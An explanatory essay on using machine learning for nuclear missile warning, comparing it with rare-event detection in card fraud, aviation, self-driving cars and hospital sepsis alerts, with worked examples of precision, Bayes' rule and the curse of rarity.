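# What Rare-Event Machine Learning in Fraud, Medicine, Aviation and Driving Teaches About Detecting a Nuclear Attack

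## How missile warning works and where machine learning would enter

Missile warning means detecting a ballistic missile launch, tracking the missile, and alerting a government while it still has time to act. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first missile warning systems during the Cold War, and American and Russian crews still watch for a nuclear missile attack. No such attack has ever happened. The only nuclear weapons used in war were bombs dropped from aircraft in 1945.

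In machine learning, a computer program uses examples to work out its own rule for sorting cases. This works best when there are many examples. Engineers in fields that look for rare events, such as payment fraud and mid-air collisions, have found ways to train and test detectors on the few examples they have. Missile warning has no examples of the attack it is meant to detect. Whether the same methods could work there depends on what a warning system does at each step and which steps a learned program would perform.

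### From launch to leaders

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the hot exhaust against the Earth, which gives the earliest sign of a launch. The satellites send their data to the ground in near real time. Software there searches the data for signs of a launch and raises an alert when a reading passes a preset limit, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025), a primer from a US think tank. A crew then judges whether the alert is valid. In the United States, one such crew is in the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado.

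Once the engines stop, the missile coasts and gives off far less heat. Ground radars detect it when it climbs above their horizon. A radar repeatedly measures the object's position by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Because a coasting body follows gravity, a series of good measurements shows roughly where it will come down. The radar's software also has to tell a warhead from objects flying alongside it, such as spent rocket stages and decoys.

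The reports go to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials compare them with other sources. The officials pass credible warnings to the president, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The sensors, the command centres and the links between them are all part of what the military calls nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. By some estimates, NC3 comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

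Detection, tracking, the officers' deliberations and the president's decision must all fit within the missile's flight time. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* puts that at half an hour at most, and a missile from a submarine close to shore can arrive much sooner. The time left for the president's decision therefore varies. The host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, speaks of presidents having five minutes to decide, though that is a round figure rather than a measurement.

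### Launch detection and attack assessment

Missile warning involves two distinct tasks, launch detection and attack assessment. Launch detection means establishing from sensor data that a missile has been launched. Attack assessment means judging whether detected launches, real or apparent, amount to an attack, and if so, who is attacking and what the targets are. The American system that does both is called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. Saltini and colleagues describe automated algorithms within it that combine raw sensor feeds and characterise the possible threat.

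A launch has a physical signature, and crews observe real ones whenever a country tests a missile or puts a satellite into orbit. Identifying an attack also requires judging the intention behind the launch. A missile leaving a test range and one leaving a silo in wartime may produce very similar infrared readings in the first minute. Officers have to distinguish them by the number of launches, the place, the heading, the political situation and whatever else the adversary's forces are doing. Launch detection can fail by reporting a missile that does not exist, while attack assessment can fail even when every sensor works correctly, if officers mistake a real test for the start of a strike.

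The main protection against phantom missiles is confirmation by a second sensor system. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, so a satellite report needs support from, say, a ground radar. Designers want the two systems to rely on different physics. An infrared sensor can mistake sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust, as a Soviet satellite system did in September 1983, but the sunlight returns no radar echo. Radar has its own sources of error, but few of them give off heat that an infrared sensor would detect.

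To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the satellite and the radar each produce a false report in one hour out of a thousand, or about once every six weeks. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour about once in a million hours, or 114 years. Now suppose the two share a weakness, so that one in ten of the satellite's false reports comes with a false radar report. Both will then be wrong together once in 10,000 hours, or roughly every fourteen months, so nearly all the benefit of using two sensors depends on their errors being independent.

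If the satellite and radar each catch 98 of every 100 real missiles, a rule that requires both to detect a missile will catch about 96. Requiring both also delays the warning, because the radar cannot detect a missile until it has risen into view. Adding machine learning at this point could weaken the confirmation. If a single program merges the satellite and radar feeds before either has produced its own result, one flaw in the program could affect both, and the second sensor would no longer be much of a check on the first.

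### How a classifier learns, and how to score one

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. In missile warning, a case could be a hot spot in satellite data, described by a row of numbers such as its brightness, how the brightness changes, its speed and its position. Someone who knows what the hot spot was labels it positive if it was the event sought, a launch, and negative if it was something else, such as a forest fire, a gas flare or a sunlit cloud.

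During training, the program uses an adjustable formula to give each case a score between 0 and 1. It compares the score with the label and adjusts the formula's settings slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the examples, launches tend to score high and fires low. In a neural network, the most common kind of classifier for images and signals, the formula has thousands or even billions of settings, and people cannot easily work out the rule from them. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) contrasts this with older rules-based software, which follows logic written by people and treats the same input the same way every time.

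The operator has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The table gives invented results for 10,000 hot spots, of which 100 were launches.

| What the hot spot was | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (positive) | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Something else (negative) | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false-alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when there is no event, here 99 times in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, here 95 of 194, or about 49%. About half the alarms are therefore false, even though the detector raises no alarm for 99% of non-events. "False-alarm rate" can also mean the number of false alarms in a given period. If the 10,000 hot spots appear over a month, the crew gets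 99 false alarms a month, or close to 1,200 a year.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that at a higher threshold the detector catches 80 of 100 launches and raises only 9 false alarms. Precision rises to 90%, but 20 launches go unreported. A better classifier can miss fewer launches for the same number of false alarms. Unless it separates the two classes perfectly, though, someone still has to decide how many of each error to accept, and the training data cannot determine that choice.

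### Machine learning in missile warning in 2025 and 2026

Computers have been part of this work almost from the start. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) traces US automation to the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment combined tracks from many radars to direct the defence against Soviet bombers. That counted as artificial intelligence at the time. The newer question is about programs that learn their rules from data.

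Saltini and colleagues expect machine learning to be used in several places. It would detect launches by searching the sensor stream for patterns, and it would combine data from different sensors to reduce false alarms and tell warheads from decoys. Later in the process, it would recommend courses of action to commanders, a role close to attack assessment and to the decision itself.

The 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, was the first to devote a section to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and said it would help process data, share it with allies and support decisions, while humans would keep the final decision on nuclear use. The tone had changed since 2019, when Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre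 and pressed for the technology almost everywhere else, named nuclear command and control as the one area that gave him pause.

The most direct public sign of machine learning in a working US warning system is a contractor's claim. On 23 September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE, new ground software for the infrared satellites. Its parent command, Space Operations Command, credited the delivery with better speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. SciTec (2025), which wrote the data-processing part, promised a dramatic gain in accuracy and performance. The company had won a further $259 million contract that April from Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, to extend the FORGE framework. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025), a version of SciTec's announcement, includes the company's claim that AI and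 machine learning are used throughout the software. The claim does not specify what the learned parts do. It could describe a network that decides which hot spots are launches or a program that cleans up images, and the consequences of those two uses differ greatly.

Other evidence is less direct. Space Systems Command says AI will filter clutter and pick out targets in a related mission, the tracking of moving targets from orbit. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) promotes AI as a support for operators who face missile threats and too much information, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Those agreements are weak evidence about warning software because they cover research and the testing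 of the companies' models.

US law has so far left open whether missile warning will use machine learning. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an archived copy of a provision in the annual defence act, records Congress's view that AI offers opportunities to strengthen early warning networks. The same provision makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A year later, a Senate draft would have required faster work on an AI platform to fuse information for early warning, but GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists that clause among those dropped from the final act. Dropping the clause removed the proposed requirement but did not prohibit the platform.

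A stricter rule is pending in a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also set up a record of failures and near misses and require the Pentagon's testing office to check military AI against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the bill was still under negotiation in mid-November 2026 and will expire if Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027.

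The ban would cover the decision to launch but not warning. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an older policy, has broader wording. It promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, and warning informs the president. But Chris McGuire, who first suggested such a commitment while at the White House, told ChinaTalk that reading it as a ban on AI throughout NC3 is profoundly wrong, and that early warning stands to benefit hugely from AI.

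Much of the relevant information is secret. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, said in the same discussion that how each country's military integrates AI is a well-kept secret, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred parts of their account from open sources. Outsiders do not know whether a learned classifier now decides which satellite readings reach a US crew as possible launches. They also do not know what data any such program was trained on, or its recall and false-alarm rate. McDonnell and colleagues judged the United States far more open about its military uses of AI than Russia or China.

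Four civilian fields publish their methods and many of their failures. Card companies score each payment for fraud, but only a tiny share of payments are fraudulent, and criminals change their methods when a detector starts to catch them. Doctors screen large numbers of people for diseases that few of them have, and may wait years to learn who was ill. Aircraft collision warnings must work the first time, and collisions are so rare that engineers test the warnings mostly in simulation. Developers of self-driving cars can record vast amounts of ordinary traffic but very few of the serious crashes they most need to prevent.

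### Faster analysis or missing data

In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies hosted a debate, reported by Breaking Defense, on whether AI should have even a limited role in NC3. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, argued for it against Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Neither wanted a machine to decide whether to launch.

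Mineiro starts with the half hour leaders may have to respond to an attack. Every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves the president a minute less to decide whether to fire back. Computers already beat people at finding patterns in large volumes of data, classifying objects and computing flight paths, so she would give them those tasks and leave judgement to humans. Operations centres can still depend on staff who type in information by hand or read it out over secure telephones, and parts of NC3 ran on floppy disks until 2019. Messmer, who worries a good deal about false alarms, agrees that earlier and fuller analysis could give leaders time to de-escalate. On this view, keeping AI out also carries a risk, because leaders could have less time to decide.

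Scharre answered by asking, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" There is none, and he said AI systems fail badly in situations outside their training data. His deeper concern was that crews would come to rely on a warning program that performed well through years of peace, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Then a crisis would produce conditions that the data had not covered, and the program would fail just when people had stopped checking it. Its peacetime record would not reveal the flaw. He pointed out that some self-driving cars have driven into parked fire trucks despite abundant data from real roads. An error rate that people may tolerate on a highway is far too high for nuclear weapons.

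Mineiro and Scharre were partly talking about different tasks. Computing a flight path depends mostly on the physics of launches, which engineers can study through tests. A nuclear crisis calls for attack assessment, where Scharre's question matters most. His flat statement that AI cannot adapt to novelty is stronger than his argument needs, and human analysts have no experience of nuclear war either. But the two still disagree on one point, because the program saves the minutes Mineiro describes only if officers accept its output without redoing its work, and Scharre expects that acceptance to fail them in a crisis.

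## Rare events and events that have never been observed

Engineers have built working detectors for fraud and collisions, even though both are rare. Their methods may not resolve Scharre's question about training data for nuclear war, because "rare" covers three different conditions, and a method that copes with one may be useless for another.

### Few by share, few in number, none at all

Card fraud makes up such a small share of payments that a program that labelled every payment honest would be right more than 99% of the time, but it would catch no fraud. A large card company still has thousands of frauds to learn from because it handles so many payments. The company's difficulty is class imbalance, meaning that one class in the training set is far smaller than the other. Engineers can correct for this, for example by generating artificial frauds that resemble the recorded ones.

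Some diseases are rare in absolute number, and so are mid-air collisions involving airliners. A hospital may see ten patients with a particular disease in a decade. The three deadliest mid-air collisions involving airliners this century happened over southern Germany in 2002, over Brazil in 2006 and near Washington in 2025. With so few cases, one odd example can distort the rule a program learns.

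Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack at all.

The differences matter for testing as much as for training. If a fraud detector catches 9,000 of 10,000 frauds held out of its training data, its recall is almost certainly within a percentage point of 90%. If a collision detector catches 9 of 10 recorded collisions, its measured recall is also 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. An attack detector can't be tested this way, so its recall could be anything from zero to 100%.

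Researchers usually classify rarity only by the share of cases that are events. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) reviewed 73 datasets and sorted them into four levels, in which events make up less than 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 10%, or more than 10% of cases. On that scale, 5 events in a thousand cases are as rare as 50,000 in ten million. A dataset with no events would also fall in the lowest level, alongside card fraud.

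The survey uses "rare event" only for problems where the training set contains examples of every class. It uses "novelty" for new or unknown patterns, including those a program must recognise after training on only one class. By that definition, a nuclear attack is a novelty, and methods for rebalancing two classes can't be applied because there are no examples of an attack to train on.

Road deaths are usually measured against distance travelled. According to a 2016 figure used in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), self-driving cars as safe as human drivers would travel about 100 million miles per death. The table lists this figure alongside those for the other fields.

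| Event | Frequency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Under 1% of cases | Research dataset, Shyalika and colleagues |
| Stroke | 1–5% of cases | Research dataset, Shyalika and colleagues |
| Airliner collision in flight | 3 with more than 50 deaths since 2000, worldwide | Public accident records |
| Road death | About 1 per 100 million miles | 2016 estimate used by Liu and Feng |
| Nuclear missile attack | None recorded | |

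These figures are rough and do not share a scale. The fraud and stroke figures come from datasets that researchers assembled, which may contain a far larger share of positives than a bank or clinic would normally see. Road deaths can also be plentiful or scarce depending on who keeps the records. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so at one death per 100 million miles, the national record grows by about 30,000 deaths annually. A company whose test cars cover ten million miles would most likely record none.

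### The curse of rarity

Driving more miles is a very slow way to make up for a shortage of crash data. Liu and Feng, who work on driving safety at the University of Michigan, explain why mathematically.

In a single step of training, the program averages the small adjustments calculated from a batch of examples before it changes its settings. This average is the learning signal, and its variance measures how much it varies from batch to batch. For a batch of n examples, the variance of the average is the variance of a single adjustment divided by n, so larger batches reduce it.

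Some examples are routine and the rest, a share ρ of the total, are informative. Adjustments from the routine examples point in all directions and cancel out on average. Only the informative examples consistently push the settings towards safer driving. The program could average all n adjustments, or it could set the routine ones to zero first and still divide by n. Both methods give the same answer in the long run because the routine adjustments cancel out, but the first includes their noise.

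Liu and Feng's theorem puts a number on that noise. Write X for one adjustment, μ for its average and E[X²] for the average of its square. The variance per example is then:

- using all examples: V(all) = E[X²] − μ²
- using informative examples only: V(informative) = ρE[X²] − μ²

Since ρ is at most 1, μ² is at least as large as ρμ². V(informative) is therefore no more than ρ(E[X²] − μ²), which is ρ times V(all), so V(all) is at least V(informative) divided by ρ. If one example in a million is informative, averaging everything gives at least a million times the variance, and the program needs at least a million times as many examples to get an equally steady signal. Liu and Feng think ratios like this are realistic in driving, whereas most studies of imbalanced image data deal with ratios of about a hundred to one.

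The penalty of a million depends on a formula for the informative examples that holds only if their squared adjustments are, on average, the same size as those of the other examples. Liu and Feng defend this assumption for the start of training, when the program's settings are random and every example produces large, haphazard adjustments. It is harder to believe later, when the program has mastered the routine examples and barely adjusts to them. If the routine examples' squared adjustments shrink to a ten-thousandth of the size of the informative ones, the penalty falls from a million to about a hundred. Without the assumption, the theorem guarantees only that averaging all the examples is no better than using the informative ones alone.

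A second assumption, that routine examples cancel out, suits driving better than missile warning. A car may learn nothing about crashes from another hour of empty motorway, but a launch detector learns what a forest fire looks like from a recording of one. Developers can therefore use peacetime data to reduce false alarms and to measure how often they still occur, but the data contains no attack for the program to learn from.

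With no recorded attacks, the method that keeps only informative attacks produces a learning signal of zero, however good or bad the program's current rule for recognising attacks is. Averaging all the data does not help either, because every example is labelled "no attack" and the program can reduce its error to almost nothing by giving every case a score near zero. Ten more years of peacetime recordings would only reinforce this tendency. The penalty of 1/ρ is undefined here, since ρ, the share of attacks in the records, is zero.

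Liu and Feng define informative events more broadly than disasters. They include near misses as well as crashes, because training a car's driving system requires both outcomes to identify which manoeuvre made the difference. Even in a recording of a crash, the minutes before anything went wrong may contain nothing useful. The broader definition can supply much more data. In California in 2021, test cars had about one disengagement, in which the automated system stopped driving and a person took over, every 50,000 miles. Disengagements were therefore some 2,000 times as frequent as deaths, at one per 100 million miles, although many disengagements involve no danger. Missile warning also has informative events of this kind, such as test launches, military exercises and past false alarms, but all of them ended without an attack, so there are no attacks to compare them with.

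Liu and Feng also consider remedies other than training on informative events. One is to use physics or general knowledge to work out from ordinary events what an unseen event would be like. People seem to do something similar, since they usually learn to drive in under 100 hours. Another remedy is to make dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that detect what a car cannot. Of these three approaches, only the last two are available when no rare events have been recorded, but Liu and Feng describe the use of physics-guided learning in safety-critical systems as an open problem.

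### The argument from missing data

Writers on nuclear policy often warn against detectors built with machine learning because there is so little data from real attacks to train them on. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that without real data from nuclear conflict, AI could fail in an actual one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list the lack of data among the reasons to expect failures in automated nuclear systems. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies the point to early warning. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, wrote or co-wrote two of these works, and the 2025 one takes the point from an earlier paper he wrote with Scharre.

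Combined with Scharre's remark about cars that hit parked fire trucks, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learned detectors are reliable only on cases like those in their training data.
2. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack.
3. Driving systems still fail on unusual cases, although their makers have abundant data.
4. So nobody should trust a learned detector of nuclear attack.

The claim about training data is broadly right for programs that learn from data alone. It has support from a closely related field, the search for secret nuclear weapons programmes, where real cases are few and their traces faint. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) summarised two days of talks organised for the US agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile. One conclusion was that relying on data-driven models without expert knowledge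 will lead to "spectacular failures in the wild".

Speakers at the same workshop gave reason for more hope. They described building knowledge into the program through simulations, expert rules or the design of the network itself. One group worked with signals whose frequencies come in multiples of a base frequency. They wired the network to connect each base frequency to its own multiples, so it didn't have to learn this relationship from data. Borders and colleagues report that such knowledge made an otherwise intractable problem solvable. This is weak evidence about nuclear attack, because they were summarising talks by people who develop these methods, and because proliferation is a rare event rather than an unobserved one. But it does show that a detector need not learn everything from examples.

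How closely a new case resembles the old ones also depends on what the detector measures. A missile's plume may look much the same in war as in a test, but the number of launches and the state of diplomatic relations would differ.

### Launches, attacks and intentions

This is why the empty record matters less for launch detection than for attack assessment. Rockets left for orbit more than 200 times in 2024 alone, so there are many real launches to study. Horowitz writes that algorithms for detecting missile launches would have to train on simulated data because there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, but a lack of attack data does not imply a lack of launch data. Engineers also understand how hot exhaust radiates and how the atmosphere absorbs that radiation, so they can check a simulated plume against a real one.

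Launch records do have gaps. Space rockets burn differently from many missiles, and tests tend to take place from known ranges, a few missiles at a time, in peacetime. No satellite has recorded hundreds of missiles rising together while an enemy tried to blind it. The number of possible attacks also grows quickly with the number of ways they can vary. If an attack could vary in six respects, such as the number of missiles or the weather, with ten possibilities for each, there would be a million kinds of attack. Liu and Feng treat this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, as a separate problem that makes the problem of rarity worse. Physics reduces it for launch detection, because one missile's plume looks much the same whether or not another missile rises 500 kilometres away.

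Physics is far less useful for attack assessment, because the orders behind a launch can't be calculated from the heat of a plume. Engineers can simulate many attacks, but each simulation will depend on someone's guess about how an enemy would behave, and there is no real attack to check that guess against.

It is harder still to warn of an attack before any missile leaves the ground. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. They were referring to intelligence about preparations, though people sometimes read the phrase as a verdict on missile warning in general. A country getting ready to strike first might look very much like one getting ready to retaliate because it fears a strike. Its leaders may not have decided yet, in which case there is no correct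 label for a program to learn.

The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces with the United States. Its output was meant to help Soviet leaders judge when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched what the leadership already believed, and the program's output then deepened the leadership's fears. In 1983 Moscow allegedly put forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83. VRYAN did not use machine learning in the modern sense. It had plenty of data of a sort, but no one could check its assessments against a real attack because none had happened.

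Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a learned system could at best report that some activity was out of the ordinary. This is novelty detection in Shyalika and colleagues' terms. It can be useful because an analyst cannot watch every base and port, and a program that flags unusual movements can help the analyst decide where to look. But the unusual activity may not be hostile. It may be a large exercise, or a frightened neighbour putting its own forces on alert.

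In the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the warning system showed the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, the words "launch" and "missile strike", although it had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that displaying "flash" would have made the alert less likely to mislead, though it would have added a step for the officer. It would also have limited the display to what the launch detector measured and left out any assessment of whether an attack was under way, for which the system had no examples.

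This argument does not apply to some nuclear work. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, identifies planning and predictive maintenance as areas where AI could help. Parts fail often enough to provide plenty of data for predictive maintenance. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention work on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack, though they say nuclear operations are for now "taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI.

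### Compared with what?

The comparison with driving is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that self-driving cars fail despite plentiful data, and concludes that a field with no data must be worse off. Liu and Feng's analysis suggests instead that developers have data from plenty of miles, but few of those miles would teach a car to avoid a crash. Failures on the road show that volume is a poor measure of useful data, but not how a detector would do on a narrower task with well-understood physics.

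They also do not show that people would do better. Liu and Feng wrote in September 2022 that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, but that is too old to settle the question in 2026. Waymo's driverless cars alone had passed 100 million miles by mid-2025, although at the human rate that distance would produce only about one death, which is too few to compare death rates. Choosing between self-driving cars and human drivers requires counting the failures of both, such as collisions with parked fire trucks.

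In missile warning, the alternatives to a learned detector are hand-written software and human judgement, and neither has been tested on a real nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts who write the software's rules may not know what a preemptive attack would look like, but have more faith in people, who can use many kinds of context to interpret an ambiguous signal. Petrov did this when he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, so his one correct judgement is weak evidence that officers in general would get such cases right.

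Schwartz and Horowitz also set out the opposing case, that AI could make early warning more accurate and so reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Recorded data can test only the claim about false alarms. A military could run a new detector alongside the old one for several years of peace and count the false alarms from each, but it could not measure how many real attacks either would miss, because the data would contain none.

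How much that matters depends on which error a government fears more. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that US officials worried mainly about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worried more about failing to notice a disarming strike. Peacetime testing can help measure false alarms, but no archive contains the share of attacks a system misses, which is the figure a planner with the Chinese concern would most want. Horowitz argues that governments confident of surviving a first strike and hitting back have less reason to take risks with AI. A government without that confidence has more reason to want an automated warning system, but it has no record of attacks to test the system against.

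Because data on attacks is missing, nobody could therefore demonstrate from recorded attacks that a learned attack detector works. This is a serious objection when a mistake could start a war, but it also applies to hand-written rules and human judgement. The missing data does not establish that a learned detector would fail, although people who raise the objection usually draw a broader conclusion than the data supports. The objection is much weaker for launch detection, because engineers can test a program on launches that were not used to develop it.

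Experience will not close the gap in the usual way either. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new military technology at first, perhaps underrate it later, and eventually judge it fairly accurately. Crews could learn about a launch detector this way, because every test launch shows whether it worked. But their experience with a program that assesses attacks would all come from peacetime, and Scharre worries that this would teach them to trust it.

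## Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Peacetime records can show how often a detector raises a false alarm. Even if it does so very rarely, nearly all its alarms may be false, because the real event may be even rarer. American hospitals have had this problem with software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The problem is far more extreme in missile warning.

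### Bayes' rule for alarms

Precision depends on the base rate π, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f. Among N cases, πN are positive, and the detector catches rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are negative, and the detector raises false alarms for f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The table shows results for the hypothetical hot-spot detector from earlier, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, as launches become rarer.

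| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of a program that never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 99% | 99.99% |

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a program sorts correctly, does not reflect the change. It was misleading in the same way for the program that labelled every payment honest. In the last row, the detector is still 99% accurate, even though more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

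Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can have the same AUC whether events make up one case in ten or one in a billion. The AUC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. If a missile watch can tolerate only false-alarm rates below one in a million, the usable part of the curve adds at most one millionth to the AUC.

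Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of a launch before the alarm multiplied by r/f. For the detector in the table, r/f is 95. At a base rate of 1 in 100, an alarm raises the odds of a launch from 1:99 to 95:99, or about even. A better detector has a higher r/f, but the result still depends on the starting odds.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

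Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to look for it constantly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a score at or above a chosen threshold sets off an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, giving a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors were already treating most of the others.

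The AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. Rarity was only part of the problem in Michigan. The false-alarm rate was about 17%, so r/f was roughly 2, and an alert only roughly doubled the odds of sepsis.

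The second version, released in 2022, is a much better detector, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems. They used scores the model had produced in live operation and set the threshold in each health system to give a recall of 60%. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but precision was only 13% to 26%. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had a precision of 7% to 14%.

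MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the health systems, 0.92, and a false-alarm rate of 4%, compared with 0.85 and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet its precision was lower, 20% compared with 26%, because sepsis was rarer there. After exclusions, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the Cleveland encounters and 6.4% of the Oregon ones. If it had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 50%.

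*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap between AUC and precision. The study compared version 2's scores for 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group, which staff did not see, with three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, the AUC was 0.94, the best of the three. But only 1.2% of encounters met that definition, and precision was 6.8% at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

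An alert with low precision can still be useful. Checking a sepsis alert may take a nurse a few minutes, and may save a life if the alert is real. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a different warning system at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers did not assign prompt responses at random, so other differences between patients may explain some of that gap.

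### What counts as one case

The precision of an alert also depends on what researchers count as a single case and how long they wait for the event. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the model's first version in two Houston emergency departments, where alerts appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within six hours, 550 were correct, a precision of 7.6%. If sepsis at any point in the encounter counted, 2,253 were correct, a precision of 31.4%.

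Both calculations used the same alerts. The longer window counts alerts that came too late as correct. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Accuracy is also misleading when the event is this rare. With the short window, the model classified 93% of encounters correctly, but never raising an alert would have been correct for 97% of them.

A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by patient with counting by prediction on the same patients. It covered 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The study used version 2 of the model without local tuning, and staff did not see its scores.

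They first counted each stay once. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Recall was 62%, precision 14.5% and the AUC 0.86. They then assessed every hour of every stay separately, using the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. Precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the average AUC fell to 0.62.

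Counting by stay makes the model look better for several reasons. Ten false alerts for one patient count as a single false alarm. The calculation leaves out false alerts more than eight hours before sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner (their median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it), which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. Precision fell similarly in the four-system study, to between 2% and 4%, when each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours. AUC fell much less in that study than in Boston, so the size of the Boston drop may be partly due to the method or the untuned model.

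Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They say this happened because patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes the useful one.

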